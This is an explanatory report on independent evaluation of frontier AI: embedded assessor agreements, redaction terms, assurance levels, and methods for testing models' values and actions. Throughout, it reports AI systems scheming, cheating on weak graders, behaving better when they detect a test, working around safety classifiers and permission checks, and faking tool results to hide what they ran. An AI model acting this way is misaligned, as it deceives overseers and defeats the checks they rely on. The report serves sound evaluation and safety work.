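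It matters whether a company must approve the release of non-public facts or redact the ones it wants withheld. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Under a rule like that, a fact stays secret until the company agrees to release it, whereas a redaction rule makes the company strike the fact out, and the evaluator can ask why.

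Delaying publication is reasonable when a finding would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Without an end date, such a clause could let a developer block publication. Developers also need a chance to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording developers' objections in the final report, where appropriate, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

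### What different levels of access can justify

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. The level describes the audit rather than the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
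| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out, practice that differs from the paperwork, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least. A partial view of the internals of key systems, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use, and interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
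| AAL-3, high | Several years. A full view of all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting, and major undisclosed training runs | Collusion, compromised monitoring tools and tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice, and several independently chosen teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

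The auditor relies less on the company's word at each higher level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, and might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it is examining is the one in use. It could report that the company had followed its release procedure for that model, but it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 auditor could report that there had been no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the parties do not trust one another, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

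In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They also thought either level could cost several million dollars a year. Their independence requirements become stricter at higher levels, and from AAL-3 upward, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

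The levels show how a weak contract limits an audit. If a developer allows only queries to one model, even a highly skilled auditor can report very little about the company. But an engagement may fall between levels, for example by including the interviews of AAL-2 but covering only the narrow subject of AAL-1, so readers still need to know the terms.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic and OpenAI to publicly promise embedded evaluation, which had previously been only a proposal. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. On 12 September Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI. According to GovAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

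The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the industry agreement announced at the end of that month, was less demanding. According to Anthropic, its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could do that without giving them employee-level access.

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their use of internal tools and systems as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports. It can, however, require redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

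OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors, each with its own scope: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the fullest published terms. Apollo Research's pilot concerns whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and Transluce's concerns the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training.

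| Clause | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, in an ongoing arrangement | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI must approve |
| Systems and records | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | In the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
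| Talking to staff | METR interviewed employees for its November assessment | Approved employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | The published terms do not mention interviews |
| Redaction | In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
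| Limits of the work | METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material | Apollo Research may explain its conditions and how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's account of an unusual clause in its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an employee mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but the logs do not show this and OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo Research can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. The clause guards against publishing rumours, but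 it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from the people who know its systems best.

Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report. This restriction matters because, as Apollo Research has argued, some of the worst risks may arise before release. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though the company covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Its published summary lists no protection against retaliation.

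Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This subject is narrow, but METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within the agreed access.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well be useful, but it is weaker evidence of outside scrutiny than the other three assessments.

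By length, Transluce's six weeks fit AAL-1 and Apollo Research's four months fit AAL-2. METR's arrangement at Anthropic has some of the continuity of AAL-3, but it does not give METR the authority to examine anything it chooses and to publish the evidence.

### A test of the terms: METR's November assessment

METR published its first major report from inside Anthropic on 5 November 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. This matters because AI that greatly speeds up its own development could leave people little time to find and correct mistakes.

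Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Only the last two weeks fell after the October announcement, so the assessment is better evidence about the redaction terms than about employee-like access.

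METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

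When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The company's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but considered this very uncertain.

Readers could check only part of METR's reasoning. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR used its right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic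 wanted to protect.

The terms did let METR disagree with its host. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also had a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which Brinsa (2026) compared with the public version in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used one indicator in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, which it could not have done from the public report alone. It suggested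 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The right to describe redactions therefore worked, but the limits on redaction did little to keep the evidence public. A narrower clause might not have changed much, because the forum's letter also lets companies protect intellectual property, and Anthropic could have defended many of its redactions on that ground. A second reader with the full text could judge whether each redaction was necessary. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. Without such a check, members of the public have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

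### Objections to embedded evaluation

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR did not deserve that trust. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosted some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

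METR has partly addressed the concern about its personal ties by disclosing them, and it took no payment for the November assessment. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but the criteria don't cover friendships. METR was willing to dispute the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that its ties did not keep it from speaking up, but this doesn't show whether it softened anything else. Using several evaluators from different social circles and keeping staff with close personal ties off the team would both help more.

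Gyges also objected that METR was too small and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is weak on this point, because American bank examiners have a legal right of access, while METR has only Anthropic's permission. Anthropic has promised not to veto reports, but it could still end the arrangement. The Illinois law will give auditors a legal right of access from 2028, but only for its yearly compliance audit.

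Others doubt how much access achieves by itself. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also lists expertise among its requirements, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face about an evaluation. METR's report supports Solaiman's point, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very unsure how to interpret it.

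The main complaint about OpenAI was that it had delivered less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but thought it fell short of the September pledge. He noted that OpenAI had presented it as meeting the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's promise.

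OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

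The lack of an agreed standard excuses some flaws, but not the approved list or the missing Slack access, because the forum's letter had asked for candid conversations and equal access two months earlier. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

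## Assessing an AI system's values

After inferring a system's values from its words and choices, an evaluator has to judge them by a standard that someone has chosen. Two evaluators may disagree about the same system because they chose different standards or because they mean different things by "values".

### What "values" can mean

Evaluators can assess a system's values without first settling whether it has an inner life, because they can observe its stated principles, its consistent preferences and how it tends to behave under pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview expresses deep uncertainty about whether Claude has experiences that matter morally, but still assesses how closely the model follows Anthropic's written values.

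A system's stated principles are the answers it gives when asked what it cares about. They are easy to collect, but a developer can train a model to give good answers without changing much else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in interviews about its circumstances, the model most often expressed concern about whether its self-reports were valid, since it might answer positively only because of its training. Its self-ratings were highly consistent across repeated interviews, but training could also produce that consistency.

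Preferences, or choices between options, begin to look like a system of values when they are consistent with one another. For example, a model that ranks honesty above politeness, and politeness above speed, should also rank honesty above speed.

Dispositions under pressure appear when keeping to a value has a drawback, such as failing at a task or disobeying an instruction. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed standing instructions to assert claims it knew were false. Asking the model whether honesty matters would probably not have revealed this.

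### Choosing a standard

The most convenient standard is the developer's own. Anthropic trains Claude towards a published document it calls a constitution, and Mythos Preview was the first model the company directly assessed for adherence to it. The model scored higher than all its predecessors on 8 of the 15 dimensions assessed and was statistically tied with the next best model on the other 7. It sometimes failed by being too cautious and refusing to write legitimate marketing copy, and sometimes by wavering under persistent questioning over whether its values were really its own.

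A result like this shows whether Anthropic got the model it wanted, but not whether the constitution prescribes the right things. Anthropic also asks its models for their views on the constitution, and Mythos 5.1 endorsed it slightly more than Mythos 5 did. That is weak support for the constitution, because Anthropic trained both models to follow it.

Law has more public authority than a company document, and courts can enforce it, but it leaves most small choices open. It may entitle a customer to a refund for a broken kettle without settling how the shop's AI refund agent should treat someone whose claim arrives a day late. Professional norms are more detailed and suit a system that does a doctor's or a lawyer's work. But professions wrote them for people who can lose a licence, and no profession's norms obviously apply to a refund agent.

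Public deliberation is another possible source of standards, for example through a citizen assembly, where a group of citizens discuss a question and reach a view. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) changed a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizen assembly. The change reduced the model's political bias and carried over to new scenarios. The experiment is evidence that developers can train a model towards an outside standard, but it gives little evidence of what real citizens would choose.

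An evaluator can combine these standards but has to decide which one prevails when they conflict. The shop might put consumer law first, its own refund policy second, and the supplier's description of good conduct last. If the agent then gives a generous refund that the supplier would approve of but the policy forbids, the evaluator marks it as wrong unless the law requires it.

### Who may choose

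In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that whoever writes a widely used benchmark gains power over everyone else. A benchmark combines test cases with a scoring rule, and its makers' priorities enter when they decide which answers count as right. Kraft also co-wrote an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, which found that several over-represented men and Western places, and that elite Western institutions had made most of the popular ones.

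The problem grows when other people adopt the score. Developers build systems to do well on it, buyers and regulators rely on it, and it gradually comes to define words like "safe". Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that uses an automated tool to score how toxic a model's output is. It became a standard measure despite known biases. The prestige of a high score goes mostly to wealthy laboratories, while smaller laboratories and marginalised users have little say. Branford and Kraft call this a structural injustice, a concept they borrow from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Such an injustice can arise from many individually defensible choices without anyone intending harm.

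Most of their evidence comes from benchmarks of knowledge, ability and toxicity, so applying their argument to tests of values is partly an extrapolation, though a plausible one, because people disagree more about good values than about facts. But they don't identify anyone who could choose a standard neutrally. Even the organisers of a citizen assembly decide whom to invite and what to ask. A developer can reply that it is responsible for its product, and that publishing its standard at least lets outsiders object. A shared benchmark also restrains developers who would otherwise grade themselves by criteria nobody else has seen.

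The objection matters most when one group's standard becomes a requirement for everyone, as it could under the EU AI Act, which requires benchmarking for high-risk systems. An evaluator can reduce the problem by stating who wrote the standard and whom they consulted, and by applying a second standard that the affected people helped write. For the refund agent, those people would include customers who write little English. If the two standards lead to different verdicts, the report should include both.

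### Forced choices

A forced choice makes a model pick one of two options, while a questionnaire asks for its views. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices on 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

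The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers chose the most informative ones to ask about. They asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model preferred each outcome. Then they fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which represents inconsistency in the answers. The predicted probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

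P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84 percent of the time. When one set of utilities predicts most of the choices, the preferences are coherent.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Three outcomes allow eight patterns of choice, two of which are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. The largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in a meaningful sense. Some of what they found was disturbing, including cases where a model valued itself above humans.

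The low rate of cycles rules out random answering, but it doesn't establish that the model values anything, since a model that always picked the shorter description would produce no cycles either. The choices were also hypothetical and had no consequences for the model. The finding is good evidence that large models have stable stated preferences, but much weaker evidence of how those models would act.

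### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studies what people had asked Claude rather than hypothetical questions. It defines an AI value as a normative consideration that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response, and it identifies values only from observable responses. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't match its description and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the paper counts that as valuing "personal agency".

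The researchers began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A language model removed those that were mainly factual, leaving 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values stated or implied in each conversation, and the researchers grouped the 3,307 values into a hierarchy. Human reviewers found the labels accurate 98.8 percent of the time.

The most common values were helpfulness (23.4 percent of conversations), professionalism (22.9 percent) and transparency (17.4 percent). Other values depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0 percent of conversations, mostly when the request probably broke Anthropic's rules.

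Those refusals are probably the most revealing part of the data, because Claude's priorities conflicted with the user's. Helpfulness in a routine editing task is weak evidence of what a model would give up to be helpful. The rare bad values were also useful because they helped the researchers find possible jailbreaks. But a Claude model did the labelling, so it may have missed faults it shared with the models it was judging. The reviewers checked whether each label fitted the conversation, not whether the model would keep to that value if it had to give up something else.

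### Conflicts between values, and moral reasoning

An evaluator can build a scenario in which a system's goals conflict and see which one it gives up. Suppose the shop's manager tells the refund agent to keep the month's refunds below $5,000, and a customer with a valid $80 claim writes in when the total has reached $4,990. The agent can pay, refuse and admit that the target is the reason, or invent a fault in the claim. The evaluator runs the scenario with no target, then with a mild one, then with a threat to replace the agent, and records when the agent starts to lie.

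OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes a larger project of this kind, which the company ran with Apollo Research in 2025. The two organisations counted "covert actions", meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13.0 percent of the time and o4-mini 8.7 percent. After the models were trained against this behaviour, the rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 percent. The improvement is hard to interpret because, as Apollo Research's *Scheming research* notes, models were also getting better at recognising these scenarios as tests.

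Tests of moral reasoning grade both a system's conclusion and how it reached it. The evaluator presents a dilemma and checks whether the system identifies the people affected, uses the relevant facts and weighs them sensibly. People who disagree about the right conclusion can then still agree that an answer ignored someone's interests. The grading criteria will contain moral assumptions, however, and "moral reasoning" is an easy term to leave undefined. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all.

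The evaluator can also change the fact that the system presented as decisive. If the refund agent's stated reason for refusing a claim is that it came late, the evaluator resubmits the claim with an earlier date. If the agent refuses again, lateness was not the real reason. Without a check like this, the test mainly measures the system's ability to write a good moral argument rather than its values.

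### Looking inside the model

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can look for evidence that doesn't appear in its answers. One method uses activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Researchers compare activations on texts that contain a concept with activations on texts that lack it, and the difference gives a vector that represents the concept. They can then measure how strongly the vector is present in a new conversation, or strengthen or weaken it, called steering, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

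*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, describes emotion vectors derived from stories about characters who felt those emotions. Steering the model towards positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, and steering it towards negative ones made it take fewer. These results contradict the assumption that a cheerful model is a safer one. Steering gives better evidence than finding a vector alone, because it tests whether the vector affects what the model does.

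Anthropic also trained a version of the model to describe activations in ordinary language. These descriptions can contain fabrications, so the researchers treated a concept as solid evidence only when it appeared consistently across many positions in the text. For now, internal evidence works best alongside behavioural tests, where it can help explain a choice the evaluator has already seen.

### Asking one question in several forms

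A measured preference may depend on the prompt as much as on the model. Mazeika and colleagues found that smaller models answered less consistently than larger ones when the wording of a comparison varied. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* includes a comparison of an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released one. The released version schemed about half as often when the instructions contained no goal and no nudge, but the two versions did not differ significantly when the instructions pushed a goal strongly. An evaluator who used only one of these sets of instructions could have reported either a large improvement or no significant change.

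The answer format can create a preference too. Requiring a model to reply "A" or "B" leaves no way to record indifference or a rejection of both options. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, which stops a tendency to pick the first one from favouring either outcome. But the average also hides how strong that tendency was, so a model that always picks "A" will look exactly like one that has no preference.

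An evaluator can test how much a question's form affects the answer by asking it in several equivalent ways. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent would rather enforce the 30-day limit or make an exception for a customer who was in hospital. The evaluator asks the question 100 times in each form. The results here are invented.

| Form of the question | Enforce the limit | Make an exception | No preference |
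|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, with enforcement first | 80% | 20% | Not offered |
| Two options, with the exception first | 40% | 60% | Not offered |
| "Which would you reject?" | 55% | 45% | Not offered |
| Two options and "no preference" | 22% | 18% | 60% |

The first two rows average 60 percent for enforcement, 10 points from an even split, which suggests a mild preference. The order of the options has a larger effect, moving the result 20 points in either direction. With 100 answers per form, chance alone would rarely shift a result by more than about 10 points, so the order effect is real. When the agent is allowed to say it has no preference, it usually does.

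The evaluator should decide beforehand what counts as a preference, for example that the same option must win in every version of the question. The report should give the range of results as well as the average. A preference that meets this standard should still be tested in realistic conversations.

### When the model recognises the test

Consistent answers can still mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This detection is called evaluation awareness. It may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity.

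Apollo Research found strong evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In May 2026, it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares Anthropic's figures for more recent models. In 43 percent of test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, internal evidence linked the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

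Those figures don't show whether awareness made the models behave better or worse, and cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting little about its effect. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may notice a test but should behave the same whether or not it is being tested. If a model did this, its awareness wouldn't invalidate the test results.

Apollo Research has observed that AI models often act more aligned when they think they are in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured this effect using a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Adding one sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 percent to 53 percent.

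This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it fits another of the post's results. On tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary coding task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. In peralice's view, Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, and has mainly become better at avoiding recognisable traps.

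Anthropic took a different approach with Mythos Preview, suppressing the vectors associated with evaluation awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that work, the company had found internal signs of this awareness in about 29 percent of cases. With the vectors suppressed, the model became more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Its rate of misaligned behaviour was still lower than the rates for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were measured without suppression. Awareness had therefore made the model look better on misuse than it was, but it did not account for the whole improvement over earlier models.

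An agent that recognises tests can get a clean result more often without behaving any better in real use. Suppose the refund agent splits 5 percent of large refunds in real use, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 60 independent test claims, the chance of a clean result is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. If it recognises 40 percent of tests, the rate of splitting across all tests falls to 3 percent, and the chance of a clean result rises to 16 percent. If it recognises 90 percent, the chance is 74 percent, and a clean result would be very weak evidence about the agent's conduct with real customers.

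When a model may suspect it is being tested, bad behavior is usually stronger evidence about its values than good behavior, though the model might also misbehave because it thinks nothing in the test is real. An evaluator can run matched tests with and without a cue that suggests a test, report the difference in behavior, and compare both sets of results with records from real use. If the difference is large and no such records exist, it may be better to withhold a verdict. In February 2026, Apollo Research did this when it declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

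### Apollo Research's four claims

No single test can settle whether a model is secretly working against its developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Because people use "scheming" for many things, the paper narrows the question to whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. Apollo Research argues that a developer can continue safely only if it can confidently make four claims. The table adds an example of evidence that would refute each one.

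| Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer | A training task that gave a higher reward for evading a check than for obeying it |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion | A repeatable scenario in which the model disables a monitor without being told to |
| The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally | One log of an agent tampering with the controls on it |
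| The developer would detect subversive reasoning | Planted examples that the monitors miss |

The claim about training needs evidence from before the model was finished. Apollo Research recommends examining intermediate versions, training tasks, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on production models increased reward-seeking, the tendency to pursue whatever the grader rewards. vigji (2026) explains in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the researchers took versions of a model from different stages of training, taught each one what its grader liked and what another authority liked, and measured which of the two it tried to please. When vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, the effect did not appear. This suggests that the effect depends on how a developer trains, so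 each training run needs its own check, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original result.

Evaluation awareness weakens the claim about evaluations most directly. Apollo Research also concedes that its scheming tests mix capability and propensity, which are hard to separate.

Whether the claim about internal use is true depends on what counts as subversion. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with permission checks disabled. These made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. Under a strict definition, disabling a permission check is subversion whatever the motive, which would make the claim false for Mythos 5.1. An evaluator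 who also required a hidden goal would accept the claim, so the two sides need to agree on a definition before they examine the logs.

The claims about evaluations and internal use depend on the claim about detection, because an attempt that no monitor can see goes unrecorded. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI covers four areas that match the four claims.

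Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also divides the problem into numbered claims but words them as estimates. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, unknown misalignment that affects its behaviour generally, and the report lists evaluation awareness among the limitations. Estimates are more realistic than Apollo Research's "never", but they are harder to refute, because a single bad incident is compatible with "unlikely". A stated rate would be easier to check. If a developer finds no attempts in 30,000 independent sessions, and its monitors would have caught any, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a company that ran a million sessions could still face 100 attempts.

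## Assessing what an AI system does

An AI system's actions are easier to start assessing than its values, because an action, such as sending a payment, either happened or didn't. Evaluators still have to decide which actions break the rules, put the system in situations where it could break them, and record whether it does. They also have to investigate problems that occur after release, since tests cover only a small part of real use.

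### Setting the rules and building the tasks

The evaluator starts by sorting actions into those the system may take alone, those that need approval and those it must never take. The shop's refund agent may refund up to $100 on an order, needs approval for more, and must never invent a rule to justify refusing a claim. Each rule should be specific enough that two people reading the same record would reach the same verdict.

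*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, suggests looking for missing rules by asking how the system could fail, which failures its safeguards don't cover, and what would happen if a safeguard stopped working. It also advises evaluators to identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall. If one of these occurs even once, the developer has to fix it and the evaluator has to test again. For other failures, the evaluator can compare the system with its previous version or with people doing the same job.

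Forbidden actions also differ in seriousness. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents on two scales, overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). A refund agent that splits a payment and records both halves openly has overreached. If it then deletes one record from the customer's ticket, it has also been deceptive.

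The tasks should resemble the system's real work. Singapore AISI would test a medical documentation system on summaries of consultations, for instance, rather than on multiple-choice questions. The shop could adapt last year's customer messages, including the angry, rambling and dishonest ones. The agent should have the same tools, safeguards and memory of earlier conversations as in real use, and some of the tools should occasionally fail. The test environment must be isolated from live systems so that a test can't cause an accident.

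Evaluators sometimes add extreme situations to the realistic tasks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes high-stakes scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. These scenarios can show what a model will do in extreme situations, but not how often it would do it in ordinary work, so evaluators should report the results separately from those of the realistic tasks.

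### Running, recording and scoring

An agent can handle the same task differently each time, so the evaluator runs each task repeatedly and records every run.

The record should include every message, every tool call and its result, the model's reasoning if the developer provides it, and the state of the database before and after. The agent should not have access to this record. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that evaluators should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protect the software that records them as carefully as any other critical security system.

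*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises evidence for this concern, which METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had worked out how to appear to run one command while running another. More than 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false tool results. The fakes the investigators saw were trials and easy to notice, but later ones might not be. At the shop, the evaluator should therefore check the agent's transcript against the payment provider's own records.

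Scoring covers both the result and how the agent reached it. If the agent must follow a fixed procedure, the evaluator can compare its tool calls with the required sequence. An agent with more freedom may reach the right result by an unexpected route, so it makes more sense to check milestones, such as verifying the customer's identity before paying. The evaluator should also compare what the agent did with what it told the customer it had done.

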